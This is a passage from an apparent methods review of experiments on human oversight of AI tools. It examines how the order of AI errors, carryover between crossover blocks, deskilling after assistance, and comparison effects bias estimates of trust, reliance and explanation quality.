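| Falling, 80% to 40% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

The average quality of the feedback was practically the same in all three groups. Ratings of the model, which combined four questions about its accuracy and trustworthiness, did not differ significantly either (p = 0.909). But people who saw most of the errors early agreed less with wrong boxes on hard images, which Pesenti and colleagues interpret as a small primacy effect.

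A gap of 0.05 is small on the agreement scale, but it is about half a standard deviation of the variation between people, much like the effect on mistakes in the cooking study. The two studies' results on reliance therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Their results on the quality of people's work do differ, because the margin of error on feedback accuracy is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an effect as large as the one in the cooking study would have shown up.

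It is also unclear whether the early errors had a lasting effect on participants. The rising-accuracy group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, before participants had much chance to develop trust in the model, whereas the falling-accuracy group saw 12 of its 16 in the second half, after a run of mostly correct boxes. The rising-accuracy group may simply have trusted the model less when most of the wrong boxes appeared.

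The second experiment avoids this problem. Its 354 participants judged 40 images in each of two sessions. In the first session, the model was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model was supposedly updated using users' feedback. In the second session, everyone judged the same images in the same order, and the model was 60% accurate for every group. Any difference between the groups in the second session should therefore come from the first.

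The first session had hardly any effect on later feedback or ratings. Feedback accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups. Overall agreement was 0.63 after the 40% session, 0.62 after the 60% session and 0.61 after the 80% session, and the differences were not significant. The ratings of the model were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34 (p = 0.821). The only significant difference was in feedback on wrong boxes, which was slightly less accurate among people whose first session had been bad (0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.70). In the first experiment, the corresponding difference was between the falling and constant groups, at 0.70 and 0.67. Pesenti and colleagues caution that both differences may be noise.

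### Early errors and last-minute errors

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether early or late errors reduce trust and reliance more. Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, found that a substantial early error persistently reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while a late one reduced it less and only temporarily. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice, but found that trust fell significantly after both early and late errors.

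In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a recency effect. Their 364 participants each saw 14 images classified for a military or social media task. The AI made either no false alarms or one, which came on the first image, on the last image or at a random point. Trust, which participants rated afterwards from 1 to 5, averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error on the last image.

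This result is compatible with a late error having only a temporary effect. Participants who saw the AI's only mistake at the end rated it immediately afterwards, whereas those who saw the mistake first had since watched 13 correct classifications. A rating taken ten images after a late error might be quite different. The evidence that timing itself matters is also modest. Among the participants who saw an error, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047), and none of the significant pairwise differences was between a severe error at the end and an equally severe one at the start.

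An oversight tool can itself change when people first notice the AI's errors. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave participants an exercise in debugging an AI system, meant to teach them when to rely on it, but participants relied on it less. The researchers suggest that the exercise may have exposed the AI's weaknesses too early, though they did not test this by moving the exercise.

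Most of these experiments used real or simulated classifiers, and people may react differently to the errors of generative AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors with 577 people and a system that generates diagrams. The experiment set the error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%, so it tests the effect of how often the AI fails. Keeping the rate at 30% and moving the errors to the beginning or end would test for primacy and recency.

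### Why the results differ

Pesenti and colleagues point out that participants in the cooking study chose what to inspect, whereas participants in their own insect study judged every image in turn. Choice could reinforce a first impression, because someone who trusts the tool may open fewer videos and so discover fewer errors. But order still affected the experts' estimates of accuracy in the insect study, so an order effect on people's opinions does not require free choice. Choice might still matter for decisions, which the insect study did not examine.

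The ability to correct the AI is a weaker explanation. Participants could move the boxes in the face task but could not fix the search tool in the cooking study. Perhaps people judge a system less harshly for errors they can correct. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) varied both the order of errors and whether people could correct them. They found no significant interaction, although with 153 participants they would have detected only a fairly large one.

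Deciding how much weight to give a model may matter more than being able to teach it. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error stopped having a significant effect when people had more say in how to use the algorithm's predictions. Participants in the face task had both kinds of control, since they could always override the box, which could help explain the weak results there. This explanation does not fit the cooking study, however, where participants also made the final decision and order still mattered.

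Easy items explain part of the disagreement, because order can change reliance only if people are sometimes unsure. In the first experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, someone who corrected every wrong box perfectly would still have an agreement score of 0.125, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by a quarter. On easy images the three groups scored between 0.13 and 0.15, so early errors could hardly lower agreement. The order effect appeared on the hard images, where agreement had more room to fall. The researchers had blurred the photographs because they suspected that the obvious errors in the earlier face study had masked order effects. Their results partly support that suspicion, but easy items cannot explain why the questionnaires showed no difference.

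The six-second limit may also have made trust matter less. In the cooking study, checking the tool meant opening and watching videos, and participants took about 20 minutes over nine rules. They had to decide how much to check, and a good first impression could lead them to check less. In the face task, participants could check the model by looking at the photograph for a moment, so trusting it saved very little effort. But time pressure might make people rely on the model more when a face is hard to find. None of these experiments varied the time limit, so these effects are speculative.

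The announced update could well explain the results of the second face experiment, because people who are told that a model has changed have a reason to disregard its earlier record. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants reset their expectations in this way, but they did not include a group that continued without an announcement. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied what participants heard about updates. Telling them that a face detector was learning from their feedback did not significantly change their trust or their estimates of its accuracy. However, the detector was 80% accurate throughout, so the experiment could not show whether an announcement erases a bad first impression. The first face experiment had no update, so an update cannot explain its weak effects.

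The size of the contrast probably matters too. The insect classifier went from always right to always wrong, or the reverse, while the face model's accuracy changed by 40 points. The evidence for an order effect is strongest when errors are noticeable, the early and late stretches differ sharply, and people are unsure enough to rely on the AI. Reviewers checking an AI's long reports or code are often unsure and cannot easily check everything, so their work is more like the cooking study than the face task.

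### One item order for everyone

Many evaluators show all participants the items in the same order. A between-subjects comparison of a tool with no tool cancels any effect that the order has equally on both groups, but the tool's effect may depend on the order.

In the cooking study, participants predicted how the tool would classify 12 images, which is a test of simulatability. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, when guessing would give 50%. Explanations made people more confident in these predictions, but the effect depended on order. Among people who saw the tool's weaknesses first, those with explanations were significantly more confident than those without, but among people who saw its strengths first, the difference was not significant. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these orders could have published opposite conclusions about whether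 explanations cause overconfidence.

The order of successes and errors can also change how much over-reliance a tool appears to prevent. Suppose a confidence display halves the share of wrong answers that people accept. If early errors have made participants suspicious, the display might reduce that share from 20% to 10%, a drop of 10 percentage points. If early successes have made them trusting, it might reduce the share from 40% to 20%, a drop of 20 points. The display would look twice as useful in the second case because of how the evaluator arranged the questions. Recruiting more participants would not correct this, because they would all see the same order, and the confidence interval would reflect differences between people but not between orders.

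A fixed item order can also create differential carryover in a crossover. If the AI's most revealing errors all fall in the first block, half the participants see them with explanations and the other half without. Those who see the explanations may learn more about what to look for in the second block. Swapping the order of the conditions does not remove this difference, because the errors stay in the first block.

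Changes over a session are also hard to interpret. In a text-classification experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) showed 144 crowdworkers three sets of 15 passages in the same order and asked after each set how accurate the system was. It was always 80% accurate, but the estimates rose from each set to the next. Round accounted for 16.6% of the variation in the estimates (generalized eta squared = 0.166). Because the experiment used only one order, it could not show whether people came to view the system more favorably over time or the later sets made it look better.

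The researchers then repeated the experiment with 94 students, using all six orders of the three sets equally often. The estimates still rose between the first and last rounds, so the fixed order was not the whole cause, but the effect was only about a quarter as large, at 0.045. The fixed order may have produced much of the original rise, or the students may have reacted differently from the crowdworkers. The two experiments can't separate these explanations because both the order and the participants changed.

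The researchers fixed the order deliberately because earlier studies had found that different orders bias people differently. A fixed order keeps that variation out of the data, but it also means the evaluator can't measure how much the result depends on the order. Although Pesenti and colleagues were studying order itself, even they shuffled the images only once for each condition instead of separately for each participant. Their first experiment therefore compares three particular sequences, and its order effect on hard images could partly reflect which photographs happened to follow which.

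## Experiments on what people keep after the AI is taken away

Early errors can change how people judge an AI's later answers. In a crossover, some participants use the tool first, which can also change their later work even if everyone sees the same items in the same order. A crossover understates the tool's benefit if people learn from it, and overstates the benefit if they keep a mistaken belief or stop trying as hard. Several experiments measure what people keep by testing them after the AI is taken away.

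### Losing the tool and losing a skill

To measure carryover, researchers need two groups that do the same unaided block, one after using the tool and the other after working alone. The difference between their scores is the differential carryover, and a crossover study's estimate of the tool's effect is off by half that difference.

Scores can drop when the tool is removed even if people have lost no skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) defines the "tool-removal cost" as the difference between working with the tool and without it at a given moment, and the "epistemic transfer effect" as the effect of past use on later work without the tool. Someone who gets 90% of answers right with an AI's help and 65% right without it may be as skilled as before they used the AI, or more skilled.

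The result also depends on what the other group did in the meantime. Trattner gives an invented example in which people later score 70% if they practiced with the AI, 70% if they practiced alone and 60% if they did not practice. People learned something by practicing with the AI, but no more than they would have learned alone. In a crossover, the comparison group spends its first block practicing alone, so the differential carryover in this example would be zero. People can therefore learn from using a tool and still show negative carryover, if they would have learned more by themselves.

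Trattner also describes a study of health claims in which participants took a short test after practice, judging four claims with the AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% with one interface and from 92.1% to 64.3% with another. Because the assisted claims always came first, fatigue, practice or carryover could have contributed to these gaps, and shuffling the claims did not rule this out.

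### Learning from correct answers

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, twelve with one of four kinds of support, and then six more alone. The AI's classifications were always correct. A language model wrote the explanations, and one group received deliberately wrong ones that described features of another style.

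| Support in the middle block | Accuracy in that block | Unaided accuracy afterwards | Change from first unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| AI's answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| AI's answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

Only the three groups that had the AI improved. The researchers nevertheless conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, citing the fall in accuracy from 86% to 63% when the AI was taken away. But this fall mostly reflects the loss of the AI's help, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount in the group that saw only the AI's answers. The researchers had predicted that unaided accuracy would be lower after wrong explanations than in the other groups, but the data did not support this.

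People do not seem to have learned much from correct explanations either. The group that saw them scored 7 points higher on the final test than the group that saw only answers, but it was already about 7 points ahead on the first test, so both groups improved by about the same amount. People most likely learned from the AI's answers, which gave everyone four correctly labeled examples of each style.

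The wrong explanations did affect how participants described the styles in their own words. Those who had seen wrong explanations averaged 54.6% for correctness, significantly lower than the 62.4% average for those who had seen only answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). Their average was not significantly lower than the 57.2% for participants who had no AI. A false explanation may thus leave people with false beliefs without greatly reducing their performance, at least on six photographs.

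Answers did not have the same benefit in the nutrition experiments in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first without help and the second with one of several kinds of support. The third measured learning, scored as the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved.

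In an experiment with 251 people, the AI's recommendation and explanation improved decisions at the time, but people learned hardly more (0.206) than when they were told only whether they had answered correctly (0.189). In a second experiment, with 268 people, participants decided before they saw the AI's advice, but they still learned no more (0.121, compared with 0.157). They learned more only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, so that they had to work out the answer themselves.

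The results may differ partly because the AI helped with each nutrition fact only once, whereas people in the architecture study saw several examples of each style. The designs also differ in what they can detect. In the nutrition experiments, each participant went through every condition, with different facts in each. If the AI made people generally lazier or more careful, their scores would change in all conditions, and comparing the conditions would not reveal the effect.

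Carryover may also depend on who takes part. In the experiments with explanations alone, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.388 for learning, compared with 0.255 for the rest. A crossover study with keen volunteers could therefore have more carryover than the same study with people who want to finish quickly.

### Keeping a mistaken belief

People can also learn the wrong things from an AI's explanations. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 laypeople played an investment game in which they decided whether to lend money to strangers. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made 10 decisions alone, 20 with an AI's predictions of who would repay, and then the original 10 again without the AI. One group also saw a chart of how much each trait had contributed to each prediction. Nobody learned during the study whether a decision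 had been right.

| Group | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Each percentage is the share of decisions that earned the participant the most money. Explanations made people worse at the task while the explanations were on the screen, and the gap was just as large after they were removed. Both later gaps are statistically significant.

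Participants seem to have kept only the lesson from the charts that agreed with what they already believed. The charts showed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, which participants already suspected. They then put too much weight on this trait, overruled the AI when it predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, and kept avoiding such borrowers afterwards. In the final block, they lent to the most competitive borrowers 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% in the group without explanations. The charts also showed that agreeableness, the trait participants relied on most, hardly mattered. Participants relied on it less while they could see the charts, but went back to their old habit when the charts disappeared.

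A second study tested 153 property professionals, who estimated the asking prices of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. They first stated how much they believed a balcony, the city and the local share of Green Party voters each added to the price. They then priced eight apartments either without AI, with an AI's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations, and stated their beliefs again. Those who had seen explanations changed their beliefs by an average of 299 euros per square meter, compared with about 166 in each of the other groups.

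The new beliefs also affected pricing in a different market. At the end, all participants priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany, without help. When the apartment was in a district with few Green voters, professionals who had seen explanations put it at 3,140 euros per square meter on average, compared with 4,752 among those who had never had the AI. When the district had many Green voters, they put it at 6,092 euros, compared with 5,231. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, so the study shows that beliefs carry over, but not whether they help or harm.

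Using different questions in each block of a crossover would not have prevented this carryover, because people applied what they had learned in Frankfurt and Cologne to a city the AI had never mentioned.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that supplies answers makes people worse at working alone. In their first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

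Much of this gap may be an artifact of how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out people who could not do fractions. But such people could stay in if they had the chatbot, because they could copy enough answers from it. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the chatbot group, so more weak participants remained in the chatbot group.

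The second experiment fixed this by basing exclusions on a test that participants took before the chatbot appeared. Among the remaining 585 people, the chatbot group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77% (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, had 168 participants after exclusions. The chatbot group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, while the control group answered 89% correctly. The chatbot group also skipped more questions.

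The damage seems to depend on how people use the chatbot. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference could partly reflect their motivation, although their scores were similar before they had access to it.

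It is also unclear how much the chatbot group lost and how much the control group gained. In the fraction experiments, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution. Control participants made more mistakes, so they saw more solutions and also got more practice. The distinction between loss and gain doesn't matter for a crossover, because either effect would lower the scores of people who used the chatbot first relative to those who worked alone first.

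Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and they caution that they cannot say how long the effect lasts. This seriously limits claims about lost skills but matters less for predicting carryover, since the second block of a crossover often starts minutes after the first ends.

Longer studies in schools have found similar effects. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Trattner summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. According to Trattner, a version of the tutor that guided students instead of just giving answers avoided most of the harm. Trattner also cites a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers with access to AI learned less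 about an unfamiliar software library.

Other studies found no clear change. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved performance while it was available but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Across 97 participants, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.307). Weaker participants may have let the AI do more of the work, so this does not show that the AI harmed them. After working alone, people who had previously used the AI rated their own success higher than the control group did, so carryover may distort ratings in a crossover even if performance is unaffected. Karny and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Trattner summarizes, likewise found that AI help with a fast-changing decision task had immediate benefits but no detectable effect on later unaided work.

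*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the AI sessions, but unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. The researchers suggest that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. But as Trattner points out, the study had no control group that spent the month working without AI. Such a group is necessary to tell whether AI caused the decline, because participants may instead have become bored, or the later items may have been harder.

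### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

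This outcome matters to patients, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other changes between the two periods. The review lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between patients as possible causes. The researchers adjusted for some patient characteristics, such as age and sex, but could adjust only for those they had recorded. A group of centers that did not introduce AI would have shown how much detection changed without it.

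*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The outcome was the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
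|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 1.03 for inexperienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12). These estimates account for differences between doctors but not between patients. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) unlikely, but a loss half that size is still possible.

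Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could affect this comparison too. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study in the final phase than in the first. They would probably have improved in that time without AI, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed at most 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of vigilance could appear while doctors switch between working with and without AI, and fade once the AI is gone. If so, a crossover with a short break would be closer to the Polish study, and one that switches conditions from case to case would be closer still.

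Using AI early in training may have the opposite effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better independently. With only six doctors, differences in talent or supervision could easily have produced this result.

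### Predicting the direction of the error

The randomized experiments give the clearest evidence because they compare people's work after the tool is taken away with the work of people who did not have it. The table shows each experiment's result and the error it would cause in a crossover study comparing the same conditions.

| Experiment | Conditions compared | Difference in later unaided work | A crossover would |
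|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | AI with correct explanations, no AI | +16.6 points of improvement | Understate the tool |
| *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* | Explanation alone, minimal feedback | +0.20 on the learning score | Understate the tool |
| *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* | Recommendation and explanation, minimal feedback | +0.02, not significant | Be about right |
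| Bauer and colleagues, laypeople | Predictions with explanations, predictions alone | −6.2 points | Overstate the tool |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Chatbot, no chatbot | −6 points | Overstate the tool |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Chatbot, no chatbot | −13 points | Overstate the tool |

Whether people do better or worse after the AI is taken away seems to depend partly on what they could already do. Few participants in the architecture study knew how to tell Art Deco from Georgian buildings, so correct examples helped them. Most participants in the fractions study could already do fractions, and the chatbot mainly gave them a reason not to work the problems themselves. What the tool supplies also matters, since hints or explanations alone leave people some of the work, while ready answers do not. The investment game fits neither pattern. The task was new to its players, and they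 had to interpret the explanations themselves, yet they were worse at it afterward.

These results are an imperfect guide to studies of oversight tools. In all the table's experiments except those by Bauer and colleagues, the AI was always correct or had the correct solutions, whereas an oversight tool is supposed to help people notice when an AI is wrong. The experiments also tested how well people did the task alone. In a typical oversight study, people without the tool still see the AI's answer and have to judge it without an explanation or critique. None of these experiments measured whether people keep that skill. A researcher planning a crossover has good reason to expect carryover but cannot safely assume its direction.

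The investment game shows how much carryover could matter. Suppose a researcher turned it into a crossover in which everyone had the AI's predictions in both blocks but explanations in only one. While they were on the screen, explanations changed accuracy by 57.5 − 63.1 = −5.6 points. Afterwards, the difference was 56.5 − 62.7 = −6.2 points. Assume that this second difference would be the same if people still had the predictions, and that practice has no effect. The bias formula then gives:

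expected estimate = −5.6 − (−6.2) / 2 = −2.5 points

The crossover would underestimate the harm by more than half. People who began without explanations would score 63.1%, then 57.5% with them, which is the full loss. People who began with explanations would score 57.5%, then only 56.9% without them, because they would still be avoiding competitive borrowers. In that half of the sample, the explanations would appear to help slightly.

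## The same question asked with both designs

No one has run the investment game as a crossover, so its three-point error is only a prediction. Researchers have studied some other questions with both designs, so readers can compare the results. Most of these studies collected ratings, which are especially prone to comparison effects.

### Four ways to explain a refusal

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied how fair people find automated decisions, such as a loan refusal, when the company explains them in different ways. An input-influence explanation lists how much each factor counted for or against the applicant. A sensitivity explanation states what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income. A case-based explanation describes a similar past customer, and a demographic explanation gives statistics about people of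 the same age, gender or occupation.

In a lab study, 19 people thought aloud about 15 fictional cases with various explanations. Their comments led the researchers to suspect that comparing explanation styles might affect the ratings, so they ran two online experiments. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that the process was fair, the factors were appropriate and the person deserved the outcome.

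| | Between-subjects | Within-subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 325 (65 per group) | 65 |
| Explanations each person saw | One style throughout, or none | All four styles, in random order |
| Cases | 12 different cases | One applicant turned down by four companies |
| Settings | Loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts | Loans, car insurance |
| Significant effects of style | Fair process (loans only), appropriate factors | Fair process and appropriate factors (both settings), deserved outcome (loans only) |

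Binns and colleagues conclude that style matters primarily when people see several styles. Their results support a weaker claim, because style also significantly affected two ratings among people who saw only one style. Judging by the reported test statistics, style accounted for about 3% and 6% of the variation in those ratings. In the within-subjects experiment, it accounted for 4% to 8% of the variation in the five ratings it significantly affected, so the ranges overlap.

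The reported degrees of freedom, which reflect how many independent ratings an analysis assumes, imply that the researchers in the within-subjects experiment treated each rating as if it came from a different person. This gave up the precision usually gained by comparing people with themselves, so greater precision does not explain why the experiment found more effects.

The materials are a more serious problem. In the within-subjects experiment, the applicant's details stayed the same and only the explanation changed, which would draw attention to the explanation. In the between-subjects experiment, the explanation style stayed the same while the cases changed, and Binns and colleagues suggest that people got used to the style and concentrated on the cases. Comparison may have made the styles seem more different, or repetition may have made people stop reading the explanations. Each participant's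 first rating in the within-subjects experiment would help distinguish these possibilities, but only about 16 people rated each style first.

Counterbalancing does not remove a comparison effect, because the effect widens the gap in both sequences. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.10 points among people who have seen nothing else. Suppose also that having seen the alternative raises later ratings with explanations by 0.15 points and lowers later ratings without them by 0.15. The first block will then show a difference of 0.10 and the second a difference of 0.40, for an average of 0.25. In the bias formula, C-tool is −0.15 and C-none is 0.15:

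expected estimate = 0.10 − (−0.15 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.25

These invented numbers are close to those of Truss and colleagues, who estimated an effect on trust ratings of 0.10 from first blocks and 0.26 from both blocks.

### Choosing a restaurant for four friends

A group recommender suggests one item to several people with different tastes. Tran, Atas and colleagues (2020), in *Social Choice-based Explanations*, asked 135 university staff and students to judge explanations of such suggestions. In their scenario, four friends had rated three restaurants from 1 to 5:

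| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The suggestion depends on the rule for combining the ratings. Restaurant B has the highest total and also wins under majority rule. A wins under a "least misery" rule because it has the highest minimum rating. C wins under a "most pleasure" rule because it has the highest single rating, although three of the friends dislike it.

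Each participant saw six explanations in random order, each based on a different rule. They rated how far each explanation convinced them that the suggestion was fair, helped the group agree and increased its satisfaction. Explanations based on the total or the majority did best, and the one based on most pleasure did badly. Participants could remember earlier explanations when rating later ones, although Tran and colleagues considered the ratings independent because participants saw one explanation at a time.

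*Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations* (Barile, Najafian and colleagues, 2021) repeated the scenario with a between-subjects design. Each of 399 people saw one rule's suggestion with no explanation, a short explanation or a detailed one. The explanations had no significant effect on perceived fairness, consensus or satisfaction, and their effect sizes rounded to zero. The rules had large effects (partial eta squared between 0.27 and 0.34), and the most pleasure rule again came last. Between-subjects ratings can therefore show a difference when the alternatives differ enough.

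However, least misery scored below majority rule in the original study, whereas people in the replication judged it significantly fairer than majority rule. Barile and colleagues suggest that the original participants may have used the first explanation they saw as a reference point for the rest. This would be a comparison effect, but the replication also changed the rating scale, recruited participants online and asked them to rate the suggestion instead of the explanation.

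The difference between rating a suggestion and rating its explanation could by itself account for the reversal. Alex gives Restaurant B, the majority's choice, the lowest possible rating, while nobody gives Restaurant A less than 2, so someone judging the suggestion could easily find A fairer. But the explanation for A was that "no group member has a real problem with it", which is hard to believe when two of the four rated it 2 out of 5. People asked to judge that explanation might mark it down.

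The studies do not conflict over whether explanations help, because Tran and colleagues had no condition without explanations. They could rank explanations but could not show that any was better than none. The replication did have a condition without explanations, as did a follow-up by the same team, in which 288 people judged suggestions for larger groups choosing among more restaurants. Explanations again had no significant effect. Each participant in the follow-up rated four kinds of group, but saw explanations for all four or for none. None of these experiments showed the same person suggestions both with and without explanations, so a comparison effect could still appear in an experiment that did.

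*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) continued the series with another between-subjects experiment, this time on understanding. The rule affected both how well people understood the suggestions and how well they thought they did. Such series are unusual. Nava Tintarev, who worked on these experiments, says in a talk summarized by Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus* that research on explainable AI has few replications. She lists the choice between the two designs among the decisions replicators need to consider, along with the baseline and task difficulty.

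### Asking survey questions twice

Political scientists have compared the designs with many more people. In a standard survey experiment, each respondent sees one version of a question or message and answers once. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies comparing this design with repeated-measures designs. Some of those measure opinions before and after a message, and others show each respondent both versions. Repeated measurement tended to give the same results with much greater precision, and the researchers encourage others to use it.

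Their first study asked about government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". In the within-subjects arm, respondents answered both versions on a three-point scale, in random order. Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalyzed the data from 453 of these respondents in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. Using first answers only, they estimated that the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 points. Using both answers, they estimated a drop of 0.278 points, with a standard error less than half as large.

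This agreement is reassuring, but a study of this size could miss a substantial carryover effect. To show this, Liu and Zhang took a copy of the data and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This lowered the combined estimate by more than a third, to about 0.18, but the carryover test was still not significant.

Much larger experiments have followed. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* varied the design of six classic political science experiments in three samples of American adults, with 13,163 people in total. As the title shows, its authors still favor repeated measures for most purposes. However, Liu and Zhang report that Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2026) found smaller effects with repeated measures than with the standard design.

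That is the opposite of what Binns and colleagues found for explanation styles. A likely reason is that respondents want their opinions to be consistent. Someone who has just opposed spending on welfare may hesitate to support spending on the poor. A person rating two explanations doesn't feel that pressure, because seeing both encourages them to say which is better. Within-subjects designs can therefore shrink some differences and enlarge others. Agreement between the two designs in political surveys is weak evidence that they will agree on ratings of AI tools.

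### Is 9 larger than 221?

Between-subjects ratings can mislead too. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is, and another group to rate 221, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum argued that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

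If this is right, between-subjects ratings of oversight tools could rank the tools in the wrong order. People who see a one-line explanation might compare it with the bare answers they usually get from chatbots and rate it highly for usefulness. People who see a full page of reasons might compare it with an expert's report and find it thin. The one-line explanation could then get the higher average rating, even if everyone who saw both would prefer the full page.

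Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) dispute Birnbaum's explanation that each number brings its own comparison set to mind. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, they conclude that the result is an artifact of the instructions and the 1–10 scale. This weakens the case against between-subjects ratings of AI tools, because participants in those studies are not using numbers to rate numbers. People may still apply different standards when they rate a single tool, but Birnbaum's experiment is no longer good evidence that they do.

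Researchers can reduce the risk by making the standard explicit. For example, "Could you tell from this explanation which of the AI's claims to check?" gives all participants roughly the same standard, whereas "How useful was this explanation?" leaves them to choose their own. Researchers can also show all participants the same two sample explanations, one poor and one good, before they rate the one assigned to them. This gives participants a common reference point and keeps the comparison of tools between subjects, but ordinary users would not have that context.

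### Guessing the hypothesis

A participant who sees answers with explanations and then without them can easily guess what the study is about, and may rate the explanations more highly to help the researcher. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is hard to distinguish from a comparison effect because both can widen the gap between ratings once people have seen both conditions.

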